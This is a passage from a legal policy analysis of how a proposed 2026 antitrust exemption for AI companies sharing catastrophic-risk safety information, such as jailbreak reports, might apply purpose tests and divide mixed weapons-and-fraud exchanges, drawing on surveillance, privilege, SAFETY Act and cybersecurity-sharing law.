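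In 1995 the Attorney General limited contacts between the FBI's intelligence investigators and the Justice Department's criminal prosecutors. The procedures still allowed a good deal of sharing, but officials came to interpret them so narrowly that one office in the department acted as a "wall", keeping the two groups from discussing ongoing investigations. Government reviews in 2000 and 2001 concluded that worry about how courts might apply the primary-purpose test had prevented necessary coordination.

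In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". The government had asked for "a purpose", the loosest option in the table above, but Congress wanted a stricter test.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review explained the new test in *In re Sealed Case* (2002). The government was the only party, though civil liberties groups and defence lawyers filed briefs against it. The government needs a "measurable" intelligence purpose apart from prosecution, and judges may no longer weigh that purpose against the aim of prosecuting. They should still reject a wiretap whose only aim is to punish past crimes. The government can't use the procedure to investigate "wholly unrelated ordinary crimes", but if terrorists rob banks to pay for a bomb, the court would treat evidence of the robberies as evidence of terrorism.

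The bank-robbery example fits Case D if one group controls the 40 accounts and uses the romance scams to pay for a weapon. Information about the scams would then also be information about the weapon.

The July 2026 bill might encourage a separation like the wall inside AI companies. To protect its exemption, a company could stop its biosecurity team from talking to its fraud team, even where the law did not require this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review criticised the older test for creating "perverse organizational incentives". It also mentioned testimony that the wall may have contributed to the FBI missing chances to anticipate the September 11 attacks, but did not decide whether it had.

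The analogy is weaker on oversight. A judge reviews an application for an intelligence wiretap before the wiretap begins, and the FBI and the prosecutors both answer to the Attorney General. AI companies would exchange information without prior review, and they are rivals who might profit from cooperating too much. A "significant purpose" test for them would therefore come with fewer checks than the one Congress adopted in 2001.

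### Whose purpose counts

Under the July 2026 bill, each company that claims the exemption must prove the purpose of its own actions, so a sender could pass the test while a recipient fails. Congress could instead base the test on the purpose of the whole agreement. The 1998 exemption was somewhat closer to this approach, since it covered "making and implementing an agreement" for the permitted purpose. Such a test would suit a joint project with written terms, but one participant's hidden motive might put the others' exemption at risk, so the bill's approach is safer for an honest sender.

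Employees of the same company may also have different reasons for an exchange. An engineer may want to stop scams, while the head of safety approves the exchange because of concerns about weapons. In surveillance cases, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review relied on the purpose of the senior official who certified the application and declined to examine who had started the investigation. AI companies would like a similar rule, because an executive's signed approval would then outweigh an engineer's messages about refund scams. But the FBI director certifies a purpose to a judge with the Attorney General's approval, while a company executive would be certifying a purpose that protects the company from liability. A court in an antitrust case would probably want to see the engineer's messages as well.

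### When a court judges the purpose

In privilege cases, courts generally judge the purpose at the time of the communication. FirstEnergy, a utility, had hired law firms to investigate alleged corruption, and investors suing the company sought the results. The Sixth Circuit rejected a lower court's reliance on FirstEnergy's later use of the advice for business decisions. Privilege depends on whether the company was seeking legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice", as quoted in Law360's *6th Circuit FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* (2025). The full court declined to rehear the case in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025).

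This timing works well for a single warning. If Company A sends a report because of a weapons risk, Company B's later actions can't change A's reason for sending it. The Latta amendment came close to the opposite rule because it measured exclusive purpose by how companies used the information.

A purpose test works less well for a project that runs for years, because the companies' reasons may change. Before the 1978 surveillance law, one court allowed evidence from the early part of a wiretap but excluded what the government collected after the investigation had become primarily criminal. A court could similarly protect a shared feed of suspicious accounts only until the month when the companies began using it mainly against fraud. That month would be hard to identify, especially for a lawyer at the time.

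### What evidence proves a purpose

Under charity law, an organisation whose founding documents allow purposes broader than the exempt ones fails the Internal Revenue Service's test, even if everything it has done was charitable. By that standard, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which permits uses with no link to a catastrophic risk, might fail on its wording alone, even if members had exchanged only jailbreaks related to weapons. The bill does not include this rule, but a plaintiff would probably cite the broad wording as evidence.

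The amount of each kind of work can also be evidence of purpose. A tax rule called *Feeder organizations* covers businesses that give all their profits to charities. To find such a business's primary purpose, the tax authorities consider all the circumstances, including the size and extent of its trade. The decision in *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* treated the size of an organisation's profits as a possible factor, but not necessarily a decisive one. If a shared classifier saved a company $3 million in refunds, the saving could therefore count against the company, but it would not prove that the company had joined the project to save money.

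A company can also prove a purpose it never wrote down. The D.C. Circuit did not require KBR to have used "magic words" about legal advice when it interviewed employees. A researcher who sent an urgent jailbreak report without mentioning weapons could presumably rely on the attached test results to show the report's purpose. Adding a sentence about the weapons risk would still be safer.

### A detector that passes every test or none

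In a hypothetical example, two companies discover that a family of jailbreaks gets both their models to help with biological weapons. They jointly build a detector that recognises these jailbreaks, whatever the user is asking for. In its first month it flags 10,000 exchanges, 9,990 about fraud and 10 about weapons, and the companies block them all.

A court could measure the detector's purpose in at least three ways. The simplest is to count its flags. Only 10 of the 10,000 concern weapons, so by this measure the detector looks like an anti-fraud tool.

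The court could instead compare the expected harm that the detector prevents in each category. If each fraud exchange had a 5% chance of leading to a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $500 per exchange, and blocking 9,990 of them prevents about $5 million of harm. If each weapons exchange had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing decisively to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 million per exchange, and blocking all ten prevents $10 million of harm. On these figures, weapons account for about two-thirds of the harm prevented.

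The third way is to look at why the companies built the detector. They started the project because of the weapons tests, their design documents contain no other reason, and they would have built it even if it had caught no scammers. By this measure, the project's purpose is entirely weapons-related.

| How the court measures purpose | Share that concerns weapons | Exclusive test | Primary test | Significant test |
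|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges flagged | 0.1% | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| Expected harm prevented | About 67% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reason for building it | All, or nearly all | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The expected-harm figure also depends heavily on the probability of contributing to an attack, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the weapons share falls to about 17%. If it is 1 in 1,000, the share rises to about 95%, and the companies could argue that the fraud benefit is insubstantial. Expert witnesses could probably defend any of these three probabilities. The method also favours whoever imagines the largest disaster, because a big enough catastrophe outweighs any amount of fraud even at a tiny probability.

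A test based on why the companies built the detector fits the bill's wording best. The bill limits how much of an action may be "for other purposes", and people normally use "for" to describe why someone acted, not everything that happened afterwards. Counting the flags would still matter as evidence, since a court might doubt that two companies cared only about weapons if they expected 99.9% of the flags to concern fraud.

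The companies' reason might also change. After a year, the detector would have prevented about $60 million of fraud at the assumed rate. Suppose one company's finance department recommends keeping it for that reason, and its managers agree. A plaintiff could argue that renewing the project was a new action with a substantial purpose of preventing fraud. The company could reply that it would have kept the detector for the 120 weapons exchanges alone that it caught that year. That may well be true, but the evidence of the managers' decision would be hard to overcome.

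### Cases A to D under three tests

The next table applies the exclusive, primary and significant tests to the four earlier cases. Purpose here means the company's reason for each action at the time it acts. Cases C and D have two rows each because they involve separate actions.

| Action | Exclusive | Primary | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: sending a jailbreak report with ten weapons results and ten fraud results | Doubtful | Close | Passes |
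| Case B: jointly testing twelve categories of harm | Fails | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Case C: sending a training method with chemical-weapons rules | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Case C: the recipient later builds a scam filter | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Case D: warning about accounts that run scams and ask about pathogens | Depends on who seems to control them | Passes if the pathogen questions prompted the warning | Passes |
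| Case D: warning about the same accounts before anyone notices the pathogen questions | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A looser test helps most clearly in Case A. The outcome under the primary test would depend on which half of the report the sender cared about more, whereas the sender could include all 20 results under the significant test without explaining each one.

Case B is harder to classify. On the earlier assumptions, the weapons tests took most of the staff time, so the companies could reasonably argue that weapons were the primary purpose. That argument would probably fail, because they chose all twelve categories to get a general picture of safety. The weapons tests are serious enough to be a significant purpose, but a court that followed the surveillance decision closely might still refuse to protect the defamation and privacy tests, which have nothing to do with weapons.

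The scam filter in Case C and the early warning in Case D fail every test because their only purpose is to stop scams. A looser test helps when one action has two purposes, but not when a company shares or uses the same tool in a separate action against fraud. Even the "any good-faith purpose" test would help only if the analyst in Case D had honestly wondered whether the accounts might be used for something worse.

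A different timing rule would help the scam filter more than a looser test would. If a court considered only the recipient's purpose at the time it received the training method, as the Sixth Circuit did with FirstEnergy's legal advice, the filter would not count against the recipient under the purpose test. The bill's separate limits on how recipients use information would still apply.

### The risk of pretext

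A loose purpose test might let companies add a small safety project to an anticompetitive one and claim protection for both. The Ninth Circuit rejected the "because of" test for privilege partly out of a similar worry that companies might "add layers of lawyers to every business decision" to keep their records out of court.

AI companies could add weapons questions to a joint project so that it qualifies for the exemption. Suppose two companies want to know how often each other's models refuse ordinary customer-service requests, so that neither has to compete by refusing less. They run 500 such requests and 20 about pathogens, and call the whole thing a joint safety test. The project would clearly fail an exclusive-purpose test. It might pass a significant-purpose test, because the companies really do want to know the pathogen results.

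Supporters of a looser test can reply that courts would still reject a sham. The company would have to prove its good faith, and the surveillance court allowed judges to inquire further if they doubted that the government had any real intelligence purpose. These checks help against invented purposes, but the customer-service example is harder because its weapons purpose is real, though small.

The bill's exclusions for price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct are a better safeguard, because they apply to exchanges of information whatever the companies' other purposes. They do not list refusal rates or release dates, but Congress could add those without making the purpose test stricter for everyone.

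A strict test also encourages pretext. If companies keep narrow records and delete results about fraud to protect their exemption, the records the court sees may not reflect why they acted. Employees could be more honest under the looser test, because a benefit in preventing fraud would no longer endanger the exemption.

How much pretext matters depends on what the companies are doing. If two companies exchange a jailbreak or the rules for a classifier, they probably do little harm to competition, even if their main concern was fraud. A significant-purpose test seems reasonable for such exchanges, especially with stronger exclusions. An agreement to delay a product is different, because customers have to wait and the companies may profit from the delay. The July 2026 bill applies the exclusive-purpose test to both, and the test is worth keeping for delays. Two companies that wanted three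 more months to finish their next models could probably find a real weapons risk in either model, and under a significant-purpose test that risk might be enough to protect the delay.

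## Dividing an agreement into protected and unprotected parts

A purpose test applies to an action as a whole, so a company can lose protection for sharing ten weapons results if the same email includes ten fraud results. Congress could instead let courts divide the email, protecting the weapons half and judging the fraud half under ordinary antitrust law. This works well for things that can exist separately, such as test results, but badly for a repair that changes how a model responds to every harmful request, so Congress would also need a rule on incidental benefits.

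### Two meanings of "severable"

An agreement or statute is severable if part of it can survive without the rest. For an antitrust exemption, an agreement is severable if its protected terms keep their immunity even when other terms have none. Suppose two companies sign a contract to exchange jailbreaks related to weapons and to charge the same price for their models. If the contract is severable, a customer can sue over the price agreement but not over the exchange of jailbreaks.

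A statute is severable if a court can strike down one provision as unconstitutional and leave the others in force. Congress often adds a "severability clause" to make this clear. The U.S. Senate text of the July 2026 bill has no such clause, but this probably matters little because the Supreme Court usually presumes that the rest of a statute survives. If a court struck down the provision keeping delay notices secret, the exemption for exchanging information would almost certainly remain. A severability clause wouldn't help a company whose email is only partly protected, because the court would not be striking down any part of the law.

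The companies can't solve the problem in their own contract either. Many contracts provide that if a court finds one term unlawful, the others still bind the parties. Such a clause determines what the companies owe each other, but it doesn't limit a customer's right to sue them.

The bill is unclear about whether courts may divide an agreement. It preserves private lawsuits over "any violation" that is not exempt, which suggests that courts should consider violations one at a time. But its definition of exclusive purpose does not allow partial protection of a single action. Companies could do some of the dividing themselves by sending the weapons results in one email and the fraud results in another. A court might still treat two emails about the same jailbreak, sent five minutes apart, as one action.

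### Four places to divide

Congress could tell courts to divide cooperation in any of four places:

| Where to divide | Example of a protected part | Example of an unprotected part |
|---|---|---|
| By term of the agreement | A promise to keep shared weapons prompts secret | A promise to charge the same price |
| By item shared | Ten weapons results | Ten scam results in the same file |
| By later use | Updating a weapons classifier | Building a scam filter with the same code |
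| By the event that leads to a lawsuit | A loss caused by joint work on weapons | A loss caused by joint work on scams |

The Freedom of Information Act divides government records by item. When a record contains some secret material, the agency must generally black out that material and release whatever it can reasonably separate. The bill's conditions on recipients already move some way towards division by later use. Dividing by term or by event needs more explanation.

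### Ancillary restraints

Antitrust law already separates the terms of an agreement through the ancillary restraints doctrine, under which courts are more lenient towards a restriction that supports legitimate cooperation. The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), in which a federal appeals court condemned a cartel of pipe makers. Judge William Howard Taft contrasted the cartel with someone who sells a business and promises not to compete with the buyer. A bakery's buyer, for example, pays partly for its regular customers, and would pay much less if the seller could open another bakery next door. The seller's promise restricts competition but makes the sale worthwhile. The pipe makers' price agreement didn't support any such transaction.

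The guidelines that the federal agencies withdrew in 2024 used a similar test. A restriction had to be "reasonably related" to a real joint effort and "reasonably necessary" to achieve its benefits (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The agencies would apply the rule of reason to a restriction that met this test, even one that would normally be illegal per se.

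Suppose two companies jointly write prompts that test whether a model will help with biological weapons, and promise not to publish them. The promise is probably ancillary, because publication could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test. A further promise to keep their refusal rates equal would have nothing to do with writing the prompts, so a court could condemn it and leave the joint testing alone.

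This doctrine separates restrictions from legitimate cooperation without distinguishing cooperation against weapons from cooperation against fraud, so a promise to keep scam prompts secret could also be ancillary. To use the same idea in an exemption for catastrophic risks, Congress would have to ask instead whether the fraud-related part of an exchange is reasonably necessary to the weapons-related part.

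Congress would also have to decide what happens to the rest of an agreement when one term doesn't qualify for the exemption. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asks the agencies for a safe harbour for AI research ventures whose ancillary restraints are reasonably necessary to the project. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, lists features that would disqualify a collaboration, including restraints unrelated to the venture's legitimate objectives. Read literally, the proposal would deny the safe harbour to a whole venture because of one disqualifying term.

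### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* is more forgiving because it excludes particular activities from protection, not whole ventures. The Act defines a joint venture as a "group of activities" for purposes such as experiments, testing or the exchange of research information, then removes certain activities from that definition. Some, such as dividing a market with a competitor, are always excluded. Others, such as exchanging information about costs, sales or prices with competitors, are excluded only if the venture does not "reasonably" require them. If competitors exchange sales figures unnecessarily, their joint research therefore probably remains protected.

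The Act's limit to actual damages also applies claim by claim, because it covers only conduct "within the scope" of the companies' notification to the government. Suppose a court finds that two companies' joint testing unlawfully cost customers $4 million and that a side agreement outside the notification cost them another $1 million. The companies would owe $4 million for the testing and triple damages of $3 million for the side agreement, or $7 million plus legal fees and possibly interest. If the side agreement removed the limit for both claims, they would owe $15 million plus fees.

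The Act doesn't list covered harms. Felstead thinks it would probably cover the joint design of red-teaming protocols and the exchange of technical benchmarks, and its definition doesn't distinguish a weapons benchmark from a scam benchmark. The companies in Case B could therefore sign a written agreement and, within 90 days, notify the government of their whole twelve-category test. The rule of reason would then apply to all twelve categories, and the companies would be liable only for actual damages, as long as they avoided the excluded activities.

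This protection is weaker than an exemption, since the companies could still lose the case. The government also publishes the participants' names and the general area of their work. But the protection may be worthwhile for a planned test, and the companies could still claim the July 2026 exemption for the weapons part if Congress passed it.

### The SAFETY Act

The Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002 (the SAFETY Act) makes a seller's protection depend on the event that caused the harm. Congress worried that companies would not sell anti-terrorism technology if victims of an attack could sue them for enormous sums when the technology failed. The Act lets the Department of Homeland Security "designate" a product or service. If terrorists then attack, the seller's liability can't exceed the amount of insurance the department requires, and courts can't award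 punitive damages.

The purpose test for designation is fairly loose. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), someone must have developed, modified or bought the technology for the "specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. A definition elsewhere in the rules omits "specific", and neither version requires this to be the only purpose.

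The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* includes technologies with obvious everyday uses, such as unarmed guards at shopping malls, software that controls door locks, and a security programme for a baseball stadium that also hosts concerts and bull riding. The mall guards presumably spend far more time dealing with shoplifting than with terrorism.

Those everyday uses get no special protection. If a mall guard ignores a robbery, an injured shopper can sue under ordinary law. If the same guard misses a bomb and the Secretary of Homeland Security declares the bombing an act of terrorism, the Act limits the lawsuit. So nobody has to calculate what share of a guard's work concerns terrorism. Athletic Business' *SAFETY Act Protects Anti-Terrorism Technology Providers Against Liability* calls the Act "not an all-hazards statute" and notes that it wouldn't apply to a natural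 disaster.

The same approach works for equipment that runs all the time, as most AI classifiers do. The Department of Homeland Security's interim *Regulations* (2003) explained that a sensor's continuous operation shouldn't prevent it from being protected when it is used against terrorism.

Companies may still fight over whether an event is covered. After the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, MGM Resorts sued survivors to establish that it was immune, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). MGM relied on its security contractor's approval under the Act. But the department had not designated the shooting as terrorism, according to the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*. The article quotes a lawyer who called the suit the Act's first test in 15 years. MGM later announced a settlement of up to $800 million, according to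 JD Supra.

Dividing by event is harder in antitrust. Victims of a terrorist attack sue over the attack, but an antitrust plaintiff sues over harm from lost competition, such as a higher price or a lost contract. A court would have to decide which part of the cooperation caused that harm. If two AI companies jointly built a weapons classifier and a scam filter, the exemption might block a claim by a supplier of biosecurity screening but allow one by a supplier of scam-detection software.

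A loss can be hard to divide when it comes from a single change that addresses both catastrophic and ordinary harms. Suppose the companies jointly write training data that teaches their models to refuse harmful requests in general, and an outside data supplier loses a $5 million contract as a result. No identifiable part of the $5 million comes from the weapons work. A court could divide it in proportion to the number of training examples about each harm, but that would be arbitrary if the training needed all the examples to work.

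Advance approval would also be too slow for a jailbreak. The department has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to approve it, deny it or ask for more information.

### Whether one unprotected element spoils the whole

Courts have sometimes held that a group loses its exemption when even one kind of outsider takes part. The outcome depends largely on whether Congress exempted certain people or certain conduct.

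The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers market their crops together. Sunkist Growers, a citrus cooperative, consisted mostly of fruit growers but also included private packing houses that grew no fruit. Case-Swayne, a maker of orange-juice products, sued Sunkist under the antitrust laws. In *Case-Swayne Co. v. Sunkist Growers* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the packing houses' membership disqualified Sunkist from the exemption. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without holding that Sunkist had violated the antitrust laws.

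The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts a type of conduct, the "business of insurance," from much of antitrust law where states regulate it. In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), independent pharmacies challenged Blue Shield of Texas's agreements with pharmacies, under which policyholders paid $2 per prescription and Blue Shield reimbursed the pharmacy for the cost of the drug. The Supreme Court held that these agreements were not the business of insurance, because they were arrangements to buy goods and services cheaply and did not spread risk among policyholders. The Court did not decide whether the agreements were unlawful, and it left the exemption for the insurance policies themselves in place.

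In *Royal Drug*, the Court also warned that exempt parties can lose an exemption by acting with outsiders. It narrowed that warning in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), holding that American insurers did not lose their exemption merely by acting with foreign reinsurers that might not qualify. The insurance law exempts activities, whereas the farm exemption depends on who the members are.

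The July 2026 bill is closer to the insurance law. It exempts certain conduct by any two or more "non-Federal entities", a term that includes ordinary private companies. The AI companies would not lose their exemption just because a bank joined a weekly call about jailbreaks, but the bank's presence might be evidence that the companies were there to discuss fraud.

Forbidden conduct on the same call would be more dangerous. The bill's exemption for exchanges "shall not be construed to permit" price-fixing, which seems to leave only the price-fixing unprotected. If two companies discuss a weapons jailbreak and then next year's prices, the exemption could still cover the jailbreak discussion. But the companies must prove their good faith, and a jury that has heard about the price discussion may not believe they had the jailbreak discussion in good faith.

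### Dividing cases A to D

Each of the four earlier cases contains something a court could protect separately and something that serves both purposes at once:

| Case | Easy to protect separately | Serves both purposes |
|---|---|---|
| A: jailbreak report | The ten weapons results | The jailbreak itself and any general repair |
| B: joint test | The 24 weapons prompts, their answers and score | The grading software |
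| C: training method | The chemical-weapons rules and the classifier built from them | The training code and what the engineers learned |
| D: suspicious accounts | The pathogen questions and bans on the accounts that asked them | The proxies and email pattern |

Dividing by item would help the sender in Case A, whose lawyer would no longer need to delete the ten scam results to protect the ten weapons results. The scam results would have no exemption, but probably no one could show a competitive injury from sharing them. The court should also protect the jailbreak, because the recipient can't reproduce the weapons results without it.

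The recipient may be unable to divide its repair into protected and unprotected parts, because a model's refusals of different kinds of harmful requests partly share the same internal mechanisms, at least in small models. An exemption that covered only a narrow weapons filter would encourage a repair that still lets scammers use the jailbreak.

Case B is the easiest to divide because the companies sorted the prompts in advance. The exemption could cover the 24 weapons prompts and leave the other 264 to ordinary antitrust law. The grading software could count as part of the weapons work if the companies would have needed it even to run the weapons test alone. The companies should leave any overall grade out of the protected part, since it would mostly reflect other harms.

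If the agreement were divided by later use, the recipient in Case C would lose the exemption for its scam filter but keep it for its chemical-weapons classifier. Losing the exemption for the filter may matter very little, because the recipient built the filter alone and Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements.

In Case D, Company B could divide its bans by account, and the exemption would cover only the bans on accounts that had asked about pathogens. But Company A can't remove the scammers' proxies from its warning if the people asking about pathogens used the same ones. Dividing also wouldn't protect a warning that A sent before anyone noticed those questions, because no part of that warning would be about weapons.

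### What internal controls would cost

A court can separate two later uses of shared material only if the recipient can show who used it and why. The July 2026 bill requires "reasonable internal controls" but doesn't describe them. Abbott suggests access controls, independent administrators and clean rooms, which are restricted settings where a few people examine sensitive data and pass on only what others need.

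The sender of a jailbreak report might start by labeling it with the covered risk and putting any scam results in a separate file. The receiving company's weapons team would open the weapons file, and an access log would record who viewed it and why. If the team decided that only a general repair would work, it would write down why before starting. The fraud team could test the repaired model but couldn't open the weapons file to build its own tools.

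A large developer probably has separate teams and access logs already. A small one may have a single safety engineer who handles both weapons and fraud. Suppose it receives 200 reports a year and spends half an hour labelling and logging each, at $100 an hour, for a total of $10,000. Setting up the system would take 80 hours of engineering at the same rate and 40 hours of legal advice at $600 an hour, adding $32,000. The first year would then cost $42,000 if the same engineer kept doing both jobs. Hiring a second engineer to separate the teams might cost another $250,000 a year, about six times as much as everything else.

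These figures are only illustrative, but they show why separating the teams matters more than the paperwork. A court might accept less separation from a small company, since what is reasonable often depends on a company's resources. The bill doesn't guarantee this, so a cautious small developer might decline to receive reports.

The SAFETY Act had a similar problem. Six commenters told the Department of Homeland Security that the application required too much information, and some thought only large companies could complete it. The department agreed that the burden was significant and promised to ask for less financial information at the start. Congress could likewise let a small developer use labels and logs without separate teams. The developer would then also avoid creating a small version of the "wall" between intelligence investigators and prosecutors.

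### A model clause

Congress could add a short clause to the bill that lets courts divide exchanges and protects benefits that companies can't reasonably avoid:

> (1) Any part of an exchange of information or assistance that qualifies for the exemption remains exempt even if another part does not qualify. (2) When a company uses exchanged information or assistance to address a covered risk, any resulting protection against other harms does not count as another purpose or use if avoiding it would make the work significantly slower or less effective. (3) Conduct that qualified for the exemption remains exempt even if later conduct does not qualify.

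Paragraph 1 would protect the weapons half of the report in Case A. Paragraph 2 would protect a general repair if a narrower one would work significantly worse. Paragraph 3 would stop the scam filter in Case C from removing protection from work the recipient had finished six months earlier.

Paragraph 3 has a precedent under the SAFETY Act. The act's interim rules ended a seller's protection automatically if the seller significantly modified a technology without approval. Commenters objected that a plaintiff could later point to a routine change and argue that protection had ended when it was made. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security decided that such changes would not end a designation automatically or retroactively, and that a customer's changes after the sale would not end the seller's protection. A seller can still lose protection by making a significant change without notifying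 the department, according to the department's *FAQs*.

Dividing an agreement gives companies less reason to add a token safety project than a looser purpose test does. In the earlier example of a joint test with 500 customer-service requests and 20 about pathogens, paragraph 1 would exempt only the pathogen results, so adding the 20 pathogen requests would not help the companies defend the other 500.

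The clause doesn't define "part", so a company could treat a whole file as one part while a plaintiff treated each line as a separate one. "Significantly less effective" would also lead to disputes between experts. If a general repair blocks 97% of weapons attempts and a narrow one blocks 95%, the plaintiff will say the difference is only two percentage points, and the company will answer that the narrow repair lets through two-thirds more attempts. The company may also have to build both versions to get those figures, which would be hard for a small developer while people are exploiting the flaw.

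The clause deliberately leaves out agreements to delay a model. A delay keeps the whole model from customers, including those who would have used it harmlessly, so a court can't separate out a weapons-related part of the delay. Applying paragraph 2 to delays could also excuse too much, since companies could describe almost any effect on customers as unavoidable.

The hardest problem is a loss that both parts of an agreement helped cause. If a supplier loses $3 million because of a joint project on weapons and scams, the clause doesn't specify who must prove how much of the loss each part caused. The bill makes companies prove their defence, so a court would probably put this burden on them too. A company that couldn't separate the two amounts might then be liable for the whole $3 million, which the court would treble to $9 million.

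## Lists of covered harms and covered activities

The July 2026 bill lists harms, so a company has to work out what a jailbreak could lead to before it knows whether the exemption covers a report about it. Congress could instead list the things companies may share, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does. If jailbreaks were on such a list, a report about one would qualify whether the flaw helped people make nerve agents or write romance scams. Listing activities would solve most of the dual-purpose problem for exchanges of technical information. It would be much riskier for agreements to hold back a product, and the exemption for those agreements should probably stay limited to a short list of catastrophes.

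### How the two kinds of list work

A court applying a list of covered activities or items has to decide what the companies did or what they gave each other. This is usually easier than deciding what a safeguard prevents, which a list of harms requires. For example, an engineer can see that a file contains a jailbreak, but predicting the worst use of that jailbreak may take a weapons specialist.

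Every item on a list gets the same protection, however serious the harm. A company would get the same protection for sharing a trick that makes a model swear as for sharing one that makes it explain how to spread plague. This is acceptable only if sharing the listed items does little damage to competition, so Congress has to choose them carefully.

Congress also has to decide how to treat harms and activities it didn't foresee. A closed list, like the bill's list of six risks, covers only what it names. Lawyers can apply it quickly, but it goes out of date. A list with a catch-all ends in a phrase such as "or other similar risks". Courts often interpret such a phrase in light of the items before it, so "jailbreaks, malicious code and other vulnerabilities" would not cover a pricing policy, but companies have to guess what else it would cover. Congress can also let an agency amend the list.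 That is faster than passing a new law, but it lets officials decide which agreements between competitors are exempt.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act's antitrust clause, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets private entities exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures "for cybersecurity purposes" and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat.

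The U.S. Code (2024) sets out what is covered mostly through definitions. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or a way to trick a legitimate user into helping an attacker. The list ends with a catch-all for any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it. A defensive measure is a device, procedure, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm another party's system without consent.

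None of these definitions sets a minimum level of harm. Two banks may share details of a program that stole $40 from one customer on the same terms as details of malware that could shut down a power grid. The Act has a purpose test, but it is easy to pass because a cybersecurity purpose means protecting computers and the information on them. The banks don't have to show that their main concern was preventing large-scale harm.

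Under the Act, a recipient must secure the information it receives and obey any lawful restriction the sender places on it, but may use it to defend its own systems against any cybersecurity threat. The sender can therefore impose strict limits on a sensitive report and none on a routine one. The July 2026 bill would instead require every recipient to have internal controls, whatever the report contains.

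Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows identifies someone and is not directly related to a threat, or use a technical tool that does so. The July 2026 bill has no such rule, although lists of suspicious accounts can easily include innocent people.

The 2015 Act has a longer list of excluded conduct than the U.S. Senate text of the bill, which omits exchanges of customer lists and of information about "future competitive planning". Restoring those words would largely close the gap that might let companies share release dates.

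The 2015 Act does not exempt agreements to delay a product. Congress listed items without requiring catastrophic harm only for exchanges of information and assistance, which restrict competition much less than such agreements do.

### Whether the 2015 Act already covers jailbreaks

AI companies might not need a new exemption for sharing jailbreaks if the 2015 Act already covered them. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about cyber threats. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But the supporters of the July 2026 bill who wrote for Just Security say that the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks.

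The Act defines a security control as something that protects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Daniel's argument is easy to see for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak looks like a way to defeat a security control, but someone who gets a chatbot to write a scam script usually steals no data and leaves the chatbot running normally. A company could argue that the chatbot has lost its "integrity" because it no longer follows its developer's rules, but that stretches the word's meaning.

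The Act's definition of a threat also excludes an action that "solely" violates a consumer term of service. A customer who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer may have violated only such a term.

The Act's coverage depends on whether an attack harms a computer system, and has little to do with how many people the attack could kill. The Act probably covers a jailbreak that makes an AI agent email a company's private files to a stranger. It probably doesn't cover one that only produces a script for a bank scam or instructions for a nerve agent.

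Daniel would like Congress to update the definitions, for instance to cover distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the national security think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also recommends amending the Act to explicitly cover cooperation between AI companies.

A list of items doesn't remove all legal doubt. A person interviewed by Computer Weekly said that some had read the Act's liability protections broadly and others narrowly. The government has published guidance to help, and CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Sharing Guidance* (2024) includes an annex on sharing between non-governmental entities. (CISA here is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the Act.)

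### The Act's temporary extensions

The 2015 Act originally ran for ten years, until the end of September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. As of 2 November 2026, it was due to expire again on 11 December (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill included one.

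Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension of the Act only if Congress also limits the government's power to pressure social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute has little to do with the Act's antitrust clause.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or expanding what they do. This is one person's impression, and the short extensions kept the protections in force for much of the period. If he is right, companies that already trust each other can tolerate some legal doubt, and an exemption matters more to those that have never shared before, which include many smaller AI developers.

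The July 2026 bill borrows definitions from the Act. If the Act expired, a court would probably still apply those definitions as they stood when Congress passed the bill. Congress could remove any doubt by copying them into the bill.

### Guidelines on televised violence

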